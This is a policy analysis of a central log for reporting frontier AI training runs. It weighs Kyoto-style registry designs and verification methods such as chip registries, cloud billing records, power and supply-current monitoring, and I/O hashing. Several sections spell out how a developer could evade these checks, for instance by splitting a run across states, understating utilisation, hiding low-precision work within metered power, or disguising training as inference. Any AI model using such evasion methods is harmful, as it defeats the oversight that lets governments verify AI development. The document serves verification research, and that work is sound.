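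The hardest Kyoto check to reproduce is confirming that two registries' records agree, because a training run has no buyer to keep a second record. The best substitute is to compare the developer's records with those of the cloud company that rents it chips. The two should agree, because the cloud company wants to bill for every hour and the developer does not want to pay for hours it didn't use. If the developer owns its data centre, it would supply both records itself, so they would not be independent.

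### A run split between two states

Suppose a firm trains a model for 90 days on 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.24 × 10^26 operations

The run exceeds a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If the firm splits its chips evenly between two states, each government sees about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so neither has to report anything.

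A central log could add the halves together only if both states had to report runs well below 10^26 operations and both reports used the same run identifier. The log could issue the identifier when the firm filed its first plan, and the firm would have to give it to every other state where part of the run took place. Every row of the table except the first shows what the log would contain if states had to report every run above 10^25 operations.

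| Situation | Entries in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States file only runs above 10^26 | None | Missed |
| No shared identifier | Two runs of 6.2 × 10^25 | Missed, unless officials connect them |
| Shared identifier | One run of 1.24 × 10^26 | Found |
| Shared identifier, but the firm reports 30 per cent use | One run of 9.3 × 10^25 | Missed |
| Shared identifier, but one site is unreported | One run of 6.2 × 10^25 | Missed |

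Even without a shared identifier, the log could search for runs by the same developer that overlap in time. Large runs are few enough for officials to follow up the matches by hand. But a developer could report the halves of a split run under subsidiaries with different names, or describe them as two unrelated models.

A firm can split a training run across sites by having each site train its own copy of the model on part of the data and combining the results from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls the use of this method to avoid oversight "compute structuring". It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent exchanges are hard to recognise in network traffic, and a firm could space them out further. Cloud companies would be more likely to detect a split run if they shared information,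 which a central log could help them do.

A lower filing threshold makes it harder for a firm to avoid filing by splitting a run. To keep every part of the example run below 10^25 operations, the firm would need at least 13 sites or separate customer accounts.

### False utilisation figures

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves, and the firm knows it much better than anyone else. Reporting 30 per cent instead of 40 would lower the example run's reported total by about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. That would bring the run below the threshold without splitting it, and the report would still pass the log's arithmetic check.

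Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a way to test such a figure. An inspector counts how many hours the chips were active and compares this with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × assumed utilisation)

In the example, 40,000 chips running for 90 days make 86.4 million chip-hours. If the firm declares only 9.3 × 10^25 operations and the inspector assumes 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 64.8 million of those chip-hours, leaving 21.6 million for the firm to explain.

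The result depends on the utilisation the inspector assumes. Baker and colleagues note that about 50 per cent is already common in training. If the inspector assumes 50 per cent, an honest firm that achieved only 40 per cent will have 17.3 million chip-hours it cannot account for. If the inspector accepts 40 per cent, a firm that secretly achieves 50 per cent can hide 3.1 × 10^25 operations and still account for every hour. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on similar clusters, helping honest firms to reach it, and adding physical measurements. These steps would narrow the margin, but the test would not work if the log received only the firm's own figures, because the firm could understate the chip-hours too.

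### Compute allowances as a stock

The Kyoto log's checks were strongest where the supply of units was fixed. States could fix a supply for AI by giving each country a yearly compute allowance. A state allowed 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, would receive 50,000 units of 10^22 each, and a firm that trained the example model would have to retire about 12,400 of them. The log could then stop a state from issuing more units than its allowance or selling the same unit twice, as it did with assigned amounts.

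An allowance would also make it pointless to split a run to stay below a threshold. The firm needs 12,400 units whether it trains the model in one state or in two, because every operation counts against an allowance wherever it takes place. The log would not have to link the two halves to the same run.

But undeclared operations use up no units. A firm that reported 30 per cent utilisation would save about 3,100 units, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat than under a simple reporting duty, especially if units were expensive. Without an equivalent of Kyoto's emissions inventories, a state would retire only enough units to cover its declarations, and the accounts would balance even if those declarations were false.

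Efficiency gains would weaken this limit as they weaken fixed thresholds, because an unchanged allowance would pay for more capable models each year.

Two cap-and-trade proposals for AI limit the use of finished models or the production of hardware and robots, rather than training operations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users. Companies could save or sell unused allowances. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots. Governments would auction permits to build them, and holders could trade the permits freely.

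A cap on hardware would be easier to verify than a cap on operations, because chips last for years and inspectors can count them. Baker and colleagues point out that under a limit on computing power owned, inspectors must search for hidden clusters but need not check what the known ones are doing. But the ledger would not distinguish a data centre that trains new models from one that serves customers.

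### Chip sales and locations

To check whether a declaration matches the actual training run, a log would need evidence from a source other than the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that firms report themselves. None has an independent technical means of verifying those figures.

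Records of who owns each chip and where it is could provide part of this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would list their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. The log could then reject a report of a run on 40,000 chips at a site where the registry lists only 25,000.

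The records would put an upper bound on a state's total computation but would not show what the computation was for. A state with 100,000 registered chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. The example run uses about a tenth of them, and the rest could go to customers' queries or to an undeclared run.

Such a registry is still a proposal. In November 2026 the US Congress was considering adding a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, to its annual defence bill. The act is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and would require a way to track their location through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would be another declaration, so the act's value to a log would depend on which method the government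 chose.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

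Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and covers chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. It could therefore provide a log with little information about data centres in the United States. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the text allows "periodic" audits. Owners who can predict an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

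### Cloud companies' customer records

Cloud records are the most mature source. To bill their customers, providers already record the type of chips, the chip-hours, the network connections between chips and often the power they draw. Ansari rates these records as "currently deployable", the highest of four grades. For the split run, each provider's invoice would show 43.2 million chip-hours. The log could compare the invoices with the developer's two reports, but converting chip-hours into operations would still require a utilisation figure.

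Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to give early warning by counting each customer's chip-hours and raising an alert at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would require reliable identity checks, which Ansari rates one grade lower, as "near-term". These checks are simple for a single provider, but a customer can spread its work over several companies or countries. A shared log could combine the companies' records if they all identified the customer in the same way.

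The largest gap is that a developer with its own data centre sends no invoices to anyone. Evidence about such a site has to come from the chips, the building or the people who work there.

### Power measurements

A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, which data centres already meter. The energy used per operation varies too much, however, for meter readings to provide a simple check on the declared number of operations.

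Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on A100 chips. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A cheater can do the declared work at the low end, let the inspector assume the high end, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses, the most that a cheater could hide is the smaller of two amounts:

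energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − *h*) × 2

The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The factor of 2 accounts for the chip performing 8-bit operations twice as fast. The two limits meet at 1.16, when *h* is about 0.42. In this worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of everything the chip could do at the declared precision.

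This is a theoretical maximum, and a real cheater might not achieve all the favourable conditions at once. But the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. The cluster in the example could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed, and 41 per cent of that is 1.3 × 10^26. If the A100 results also held for the cluster's faster chips, the meter could miss a second run as large as the declared one.

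With the tightest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the maximum fell to 5.9 per cent. For the example cluster, that is 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the EU's threshold.

Power data are better at showing that training is taking place. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, using only a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases without a main training run.

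Of the eight hiding methods tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the irregular training also needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

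These results come from simulated power data, since the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. Other workloads whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but rates identifying AI workloads as "near-term". In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. The simulations now provide some, and the next step is a trial at a working data centre.

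### Measurements inside the data centre

Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each against a detector prepared for the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but less under the fourth.

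Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to what a log would need. The program learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, rather than learning to recognise forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, answering prompts or training. On the test day, the program found all 188 hidden training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

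The weakness is the reference recording, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second segments of permitted work. After 18 segments of training were added, the program missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no additional alarms. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training did not reveal the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what was running when they made the recording. The experiment used a very small model on a single chip, so it does not show how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

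Inspectors could also monitor the data going in and out of a building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that computes a *hash* of all this traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The firm keeps the data, and an inspector can later choose some hashes and ask to have the data behind them checked in a secure facility. If the firm had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

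The method would suit an international log, which could store the hashes without receiving a firm's secrets. But the device exists only as a specification. Its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to make it hard to get the results of a hidden run out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the run itself.

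The most direct evidence would come from counters inside the chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and an operator might tamper with them through the chip's software. Ansari rates secure on-chip metering as still requiring research, and cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that enough chips would have the feature four years after that. Even if work began now, a log could not rely on such counters before about 2032.

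The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines several of these methods. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and a central technical body would rerun declared work to check that the declarations were accurate. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. A reporting agreement would probably not require that, but it could record which declarations had been tested and how.

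### Sites that nobody has declared

Meters and probes are useful only at sites that inspectors know about. If the firm in the example declares only one of its two data centres, the measurements there can all match its report of 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. They suggest intelligence work, and note that whistleblowers could include construction workers and suppliers' employees as well as AI researchers. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site.

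Of the records discussed here, only chip sales could let a log detect a missing site by itself. If a manufacturer reports selling 40,000 chips to a firm and the firm's declared sites contain 20,000, the log can flag the difference without knowing where the other 20,000 are. This check works only for recorded sales, so it would miss smuggled chips.

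## Whether the centre should block, compare or only record

Each training run could need clearance from a central log before it starts, as transfers did under Kyoto. The log could instead compare states' reports afterwards, as the UN secretariat does under the Paris Agreement, or only store what the national registries send. The three designs differ mainly in who has to act when something is wrong, and how soon.

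### One run under each design

Suppose a Canadian firm plans to do the training run from the earlier example (1.24 × 10^26 operations) on 40,000 chips rented from a data centre in Norway. Both countries belong to the agreement.

If the log had to clear the run, the firm would send its plan to Canada's registry, which would check it and forward it to the log. The log would run its own checks and confirm with Norway's registry that the data centre had enough chips. If a check failed, the log would send a response code to Canada's registry, which would tell the firm not to start.

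Someone would still have to enforce the refusal. Kyoto's log could block a sale because the buyer's registry received only the transfers that the log had approved. A training run needs nothing from the log, so only whoever controls the chips can stop it, in this case the Norwegian data centre. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sketches a licensing rule under which national law would forbid data centres to supply computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects. But a firm that owns its chips has no outside supplier to refuse it.

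If the log only compared reports, the firm could start without waiting. It would file a plan and a final report in Canada, and the data centre would report its chip-hours in Norway. Both registries would send their entries to the log under the same run code. If Canada's entry showed 60 million chip-hours and Norway's showed 86.4 million, the log would notify both registries. Each would question its own company, and whichever had the wrong figure would correct it. If neither changed its figure, reviewers would examine the case and report to the members, much as under the Paris procedure, but the model might already be on sale by then.

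A log that only stored reports would time-stamp Canada's entry and return a receipt. Nobody at the centre would act on the contents, but the record could still be useful later. The UNFCCC's communication standards for Paris registries have two aims, one of which is to prevent either party to a transfer from later denying that it happened or disputing its time or content. The log would similarly prevent Canada from quietly lowering a declared figure after an accident had drawn attention to the model.

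### Grounds for refusing a run

If the log can refuse training runs, the number of operations is a poor reason for refusing one. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats compute only as a first filter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls limits on large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk, and expects that some large runs may eventually be safe if the developer can make a strong case for them.

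Governments could make that judgement, and the log would reject a planned run only if it lacked national approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says countries may soon require approval before the largest runs, and proposes an international agency to monitor these national systems.

A limit based on capability would be harder to apply in advance. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers can forecast a planned model's loss but can measure it only once training is under way, so a log that cleared runs beforehand would have to rely on the developer's forecast.

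### Outages

In its worst recorded year, the Kyoto log was offline for about 3 per cent of the time, including maintenance. If an outage left a firm waiting for clearance with 40,000 idle chips, at USD 2 per chip-hour, the delay would cost it USD 80,000 an hour, or USD 1.9 million a day. Firms could avoid most of this cost by filing early. If plans were due 30 days before the start of a run and the log normally processed them within a day, only an outage of about four weeks or longer would delay the run.

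The agreement would still need a rule for runs that had received no answer by their start date. If no answer meant refusal, anyone who could take the log offline could delay large runs in every member state. A hacker might do this, but so might governments that did not pay their fees. The Kyoto log nearly closed at the end of 2025 for lack of an agreed budget. If no answer meant permission, a firm with something to hide could file during an outage, and a hostile state would have a reason to cause one.

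A compromise would let the national registry give provisional clearance, which the log would review once it was working again. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a firm could pause a run that failed the late check and resume it after correcting the fault. Kyoto's remedy of cancelling stalled transfers after 24 hours would not work here, because cancelling the entry for a run would not undo weeks of training.

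Outages matter much less if the log only compares or stores reports, because the registries can keep their entries and send them later. The Paris hub already works this way, with registries collecting their messages when they are ready. For training runs, the remaining risk is backdating, since a registry could falsely claim to have received a plan before the outage. The log could accept such claims only for the days it was down.

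### States that ignore the centre

A government that thought the check was wrong, or that wanted the model, might allow a run the log had refused. The model would be just as useful despite the refusal, unlike rejected Kyoto units. The log could only notify the other members, who would have to decide how to respond.

Against such a government, the main benefit of clearance is an early warning. A log that compared reports could give other members nearly the same warning if firms had to file their plans before training.

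A government could also avoid the log by claiming an exemption. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. If the log blocked a run, the government could take it over as a security project, and the firm would no longer have to report it. Powerful states probably wouldn't join without such an exemption. The log could at least record that a plan had been withdrawn for this reason, so members could see how often it happened.

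When a log compares reports, a state can ignore a discrepancy by never sending a correction. One unanswered query might be an oversight, but a series would be evidence that the state was not checking its firms. Publicity may not deter a government that has decided to cheat. A log that only stores reports flags no discrepancies, so it avoids confrontation but gives members the least reason to trust one another's figures.

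### Weak national registries

A firm that wanted to avoid questions could train its model in the member state with the weakest registry. Central clearance might make this worse, because it would give international approval to a plan that nobody had examined properly. Comparison would catch a false report only if the other record was more accurate. In the example, careful records in Norway would protect against poor ones in Canada, but not if the firm also owned the data centre.

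Under the UNFCCC's Paris standards, if a registry reuses a one-time code or fails three times to supply a correct security code, the hub automatically takes it offline until someone has investigated. This helps against forged messages, but it would not catch a genuine registry that forwarded a firm's false figures.

A government that cannot run a good registry could ask an international organisation to monitor its firms directly, an option in Trager and colleagues' proposal. The government would keep the power to punish those firms. This would save a small state the cost of building an agency and protecting its data, but it would also give international officials direct access to firms' technical secrets, which Trager and colleagues otherwise want to avoid. They expect countries with the most advanced firms to do their own monitoring.

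National registries limit the damage from a leak, because each holds detailed files only on firms in its own country. A break-in at a central body with full copies would expose every firm. This is a strong reason to send the centre as little data as possible.

### What the centre needs to hold

The Kyoto log and the Paris hub work without account owners' identities. A log for training runs could likewise leave names, model designs and training data in the national registries, though it would still need a few fields to make comparisons.

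| Field | What the log could check with it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run code, the same in every state | Whether parts in different states add up to a reportable run | Nothing by itself |
| Developer code instead of a name | Whether one firm has several runs at the same time | The firm, if its country has only one large developer |
| Operations, as a range | How many large runs take place, and the minimum size of a split run | Roughly how efficient the firm's methods are |
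| Start and end dates | Whether the plan came before the run | When a new model might appear |
| Site code and chip-hours | Whether the developer and data centre agree, and whether two reports claim the same chips | How much computing capacity the firm has |
| Hash of the national file | Whether anyone has changed the file since | Nothing about its contents |

Ranges would be precise enough for some checks. If the firm split its run equally between two states, each half would use 6.2 × 10^25 operations and fall in the range from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26. Two entries in that range always total at least 10^26, so the log could detect the split run without exact figures.

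Developer codes would protect firms' identities less well than account numbers did under Kyoto. Germany's emissions registry alone had nearly 2,000 users, but Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which ends around mid-2025, includes only 12 developers. Mistral is the only French developer on the list and Aramco the only Saudi one, so an entry from either country would probably have identified the firm.

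Even the number of operations can be a trade secret. Trager and colleagues point out that someone who knows a model's compute and its scores on standard tests can estimate how efficient its training was without seeing the methods. If two models had the same scores and one had used a quarter of the compute, a rival would learn that a method existed that needed far less compute. Reporting compute in wide ranges would hide small differences in efficiency, but not one this large.

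METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a firm may want to keep out of a published report, even when it has shared the information with the evaluator. METR, which tests AI models and assesses their risks, had extensive access to Anthropic's information. Anthropic then removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing.

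A national registry could do something similar by examining the full file and sending the centre only the result. Other states would then have to trust that registry's judgement. If they did not, selected inspectors could examine the file inside the country and use the hash to confirm that it was the original. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, handles intelligence from its members in a comparable way. According to Trager and colleagues, it restricts such material to a few staff, requires them to sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks.

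Sending less data also makes the log less useful. Without site codes, it could not detect when two reports listed the same chips, and without developer codes, it could not connect related runs. Members would have to agree, for each field, whether the checks it made possible justified sharing it.

### Few reports, but a case for automation

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list appeared over a little more than two years, or slightly more than one a month. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22, which would raise the rate to about two a month. The list covers only models that developers have disclosed and does not separately count later versions built on the same base model, so the number of reportable runs would have been higher, but still far below Kyoto's peak of 26,500 transactions a month.

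A threshold of 10^26 operations would produce fewer reports at first. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that level, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both projections may be too high, because Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than outsiders had thought.

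The log's workload would stay small even as the number of models grew. If the number of models above 10^25 operations rose from 33 in mid-2025 to 306 at the end of 2028, the top of Kumar and Manning's forecast, there would be about 78 new ones a year. With ten messages for each run, covering plans, updates, final reports and the data centre's entries, the log would handle about 65 messages a month, few enough for a small team of officials to read them all.

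Automatic checks would still have advantages. An official who questioned one country's report and accepted another's could seem biased, especially if the countries were rivals. A published rule that gave every registry the same response code would be easier to defend. Automatic checks would also be faster, which would matter if firms had to wait for clearance. But they can also block honest corrections, as Liechtenstein found. With so few reports, people could review each failed check before it had any consequences.

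Each report would be expensive, but its cost would be small compared with that of the run itself. The Kyoto log cost about EUR 1.3 million a year at the end. Divided among 78 runs, that would be roughly EUR 17,000 each, while renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs around USD 14 million. Stronger security would increase the cost of reporting.

The number of entries would rise sharply if an agreement covered all computing work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every workload, with its chip-hours and other details, and publish how it divided its computing power between activities such as research and serving customers. In their example, a slowdown reduces the share for research into new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that robust audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried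 to cheat. Only software could process so many entries, but the company and its auditors could keep the detailed database, and a central log would need only the totals.

### Why a state would connect

Kyoto states connected to the log to trade, and Russia left once it had little more to gain from trading. Reporting training runs offers no such benefit, so a state that refused to connect would lose nothing unless other countries made some benefit conditional on connecting.

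Trager and colleagues propose certifying states' oversight of AI. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. A working registry that answers the log's queries could be one condition for a certificate.

A stronger version would require a state to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments often avoid punishing a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes others will bear the cost. If the bans were already law, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

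Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force assesses states' anti-money-laundering rules. Trager and colleagues report that the share of states complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. Both examples suggest that market access can get governments to adopt rules, but neither involved a technology in which the leading powers were competing for a military advantage.

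Trager and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Powerful states share an interest in safe aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge, and some might use the organisation to learn about rivals' technology. If one large market left the stronger version of the agreement, others might follow until it collapsed. The bans would also have to satisfy world trade rules, under which a government may need to show that a ban helps achieve its purpose and that no less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed bans would probably pass. Finding out whether a product's maker had used AI from an uncertified country could also be difficult.

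Chips are the most obvious benefit to withhold, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also treats access to them as a key incentive. But withholding them would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips and trained 26 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. The offer of chips might not persuade China either. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, because exporting states also consider other factors, so China could accept the reporting duty and still be unable to buy the chips.

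States outside the agreement might also have an alternative to joining it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental AI body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). If Western governments used trade bans to enforce membership of their registry, a rival group could set up its own, and neither centre would have a full list of large runs.

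A milder incentive would be to share totals, efficiency trends and warnings about discrepancies only with states that contributed. This would harm outsiders less than a trade ban, so it would provoke less resistance but also put less pressure on them to join.

### Hybrid, direct filing or declarations alone

The argument for a hybrid registry is that national and central bodies can learn different things. A national authority can inspect a firm and compel answers under its own law, while a central body can see parts of a run that lie in different countries. Trager and colleagues make the first half of this argument when they describe national regulators as a "firewall" that limits the flow of secrets to international officials. The international organisation they propose would assess governments rather than individual runs, so they support dividing work between the two levels but not specifically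 a Kyoto-style log.

The main objection is that a government may protect its own companies. If the developer, the data centre and the registry are all in one country, the centre receives only what that government chooses to send. A hybrid then adds little to a simple declaration unless chip sales, measurements or inspections provide other evidence. The hybrid is most useful for runs like the one in Norway, where two states hold separate records.

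Direct filing would remove the weak national registry. A firm would submit one report for a run in several countries, and one body would apply the same rules to everyone. Trager and colleagues cite a 2023 piece on governing superintelligence by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever when discussing proposals for central monitoring and inspection modelled on the IAEA. Some firms are willing to disclose information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and verify such figures.

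But Anthropic chose these measurements itself, and a competitor could choose others or publish nothing. The EU can require direct filing because it can fine firms that sell in its market. A world body would have no such power unless governments granted it, and a government might forbid its firms to send sensitive data abroad. The IAEA is also an awkward model. Trager and colleagues note that its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. They add that it refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response.

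In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This leaves open whether firms would report directly to such a body.

Declarations between governments need the least new machinery, and the United States and China have already started to build a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a plan for the two governments to alert each other to incidents that threaten national security. They agreed on a communication channel within days, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). American and Chinese companies trained 30 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so an exchange of training-run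 reports between these two governments could cover most of the largest runs. Two governments hardly need a central log to relay their messages, whereas twenty would have 190 pairs to connect.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the climate agreement, also leaves oversight of safety standards to national authorities. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it, but the United States and China did not. The signatories recognised the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help them share information on serious incidents, but did not commit to creating one.

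A declaration is only as credible as the government that makes it. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspections to those of a lift company, and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might carry less weight. The United States and China lack a way to test each other's claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries still need more research and testing to identify arrangements both would accept. A log that compares reports could be added later, once more states have joined and have separate records of the same runs.
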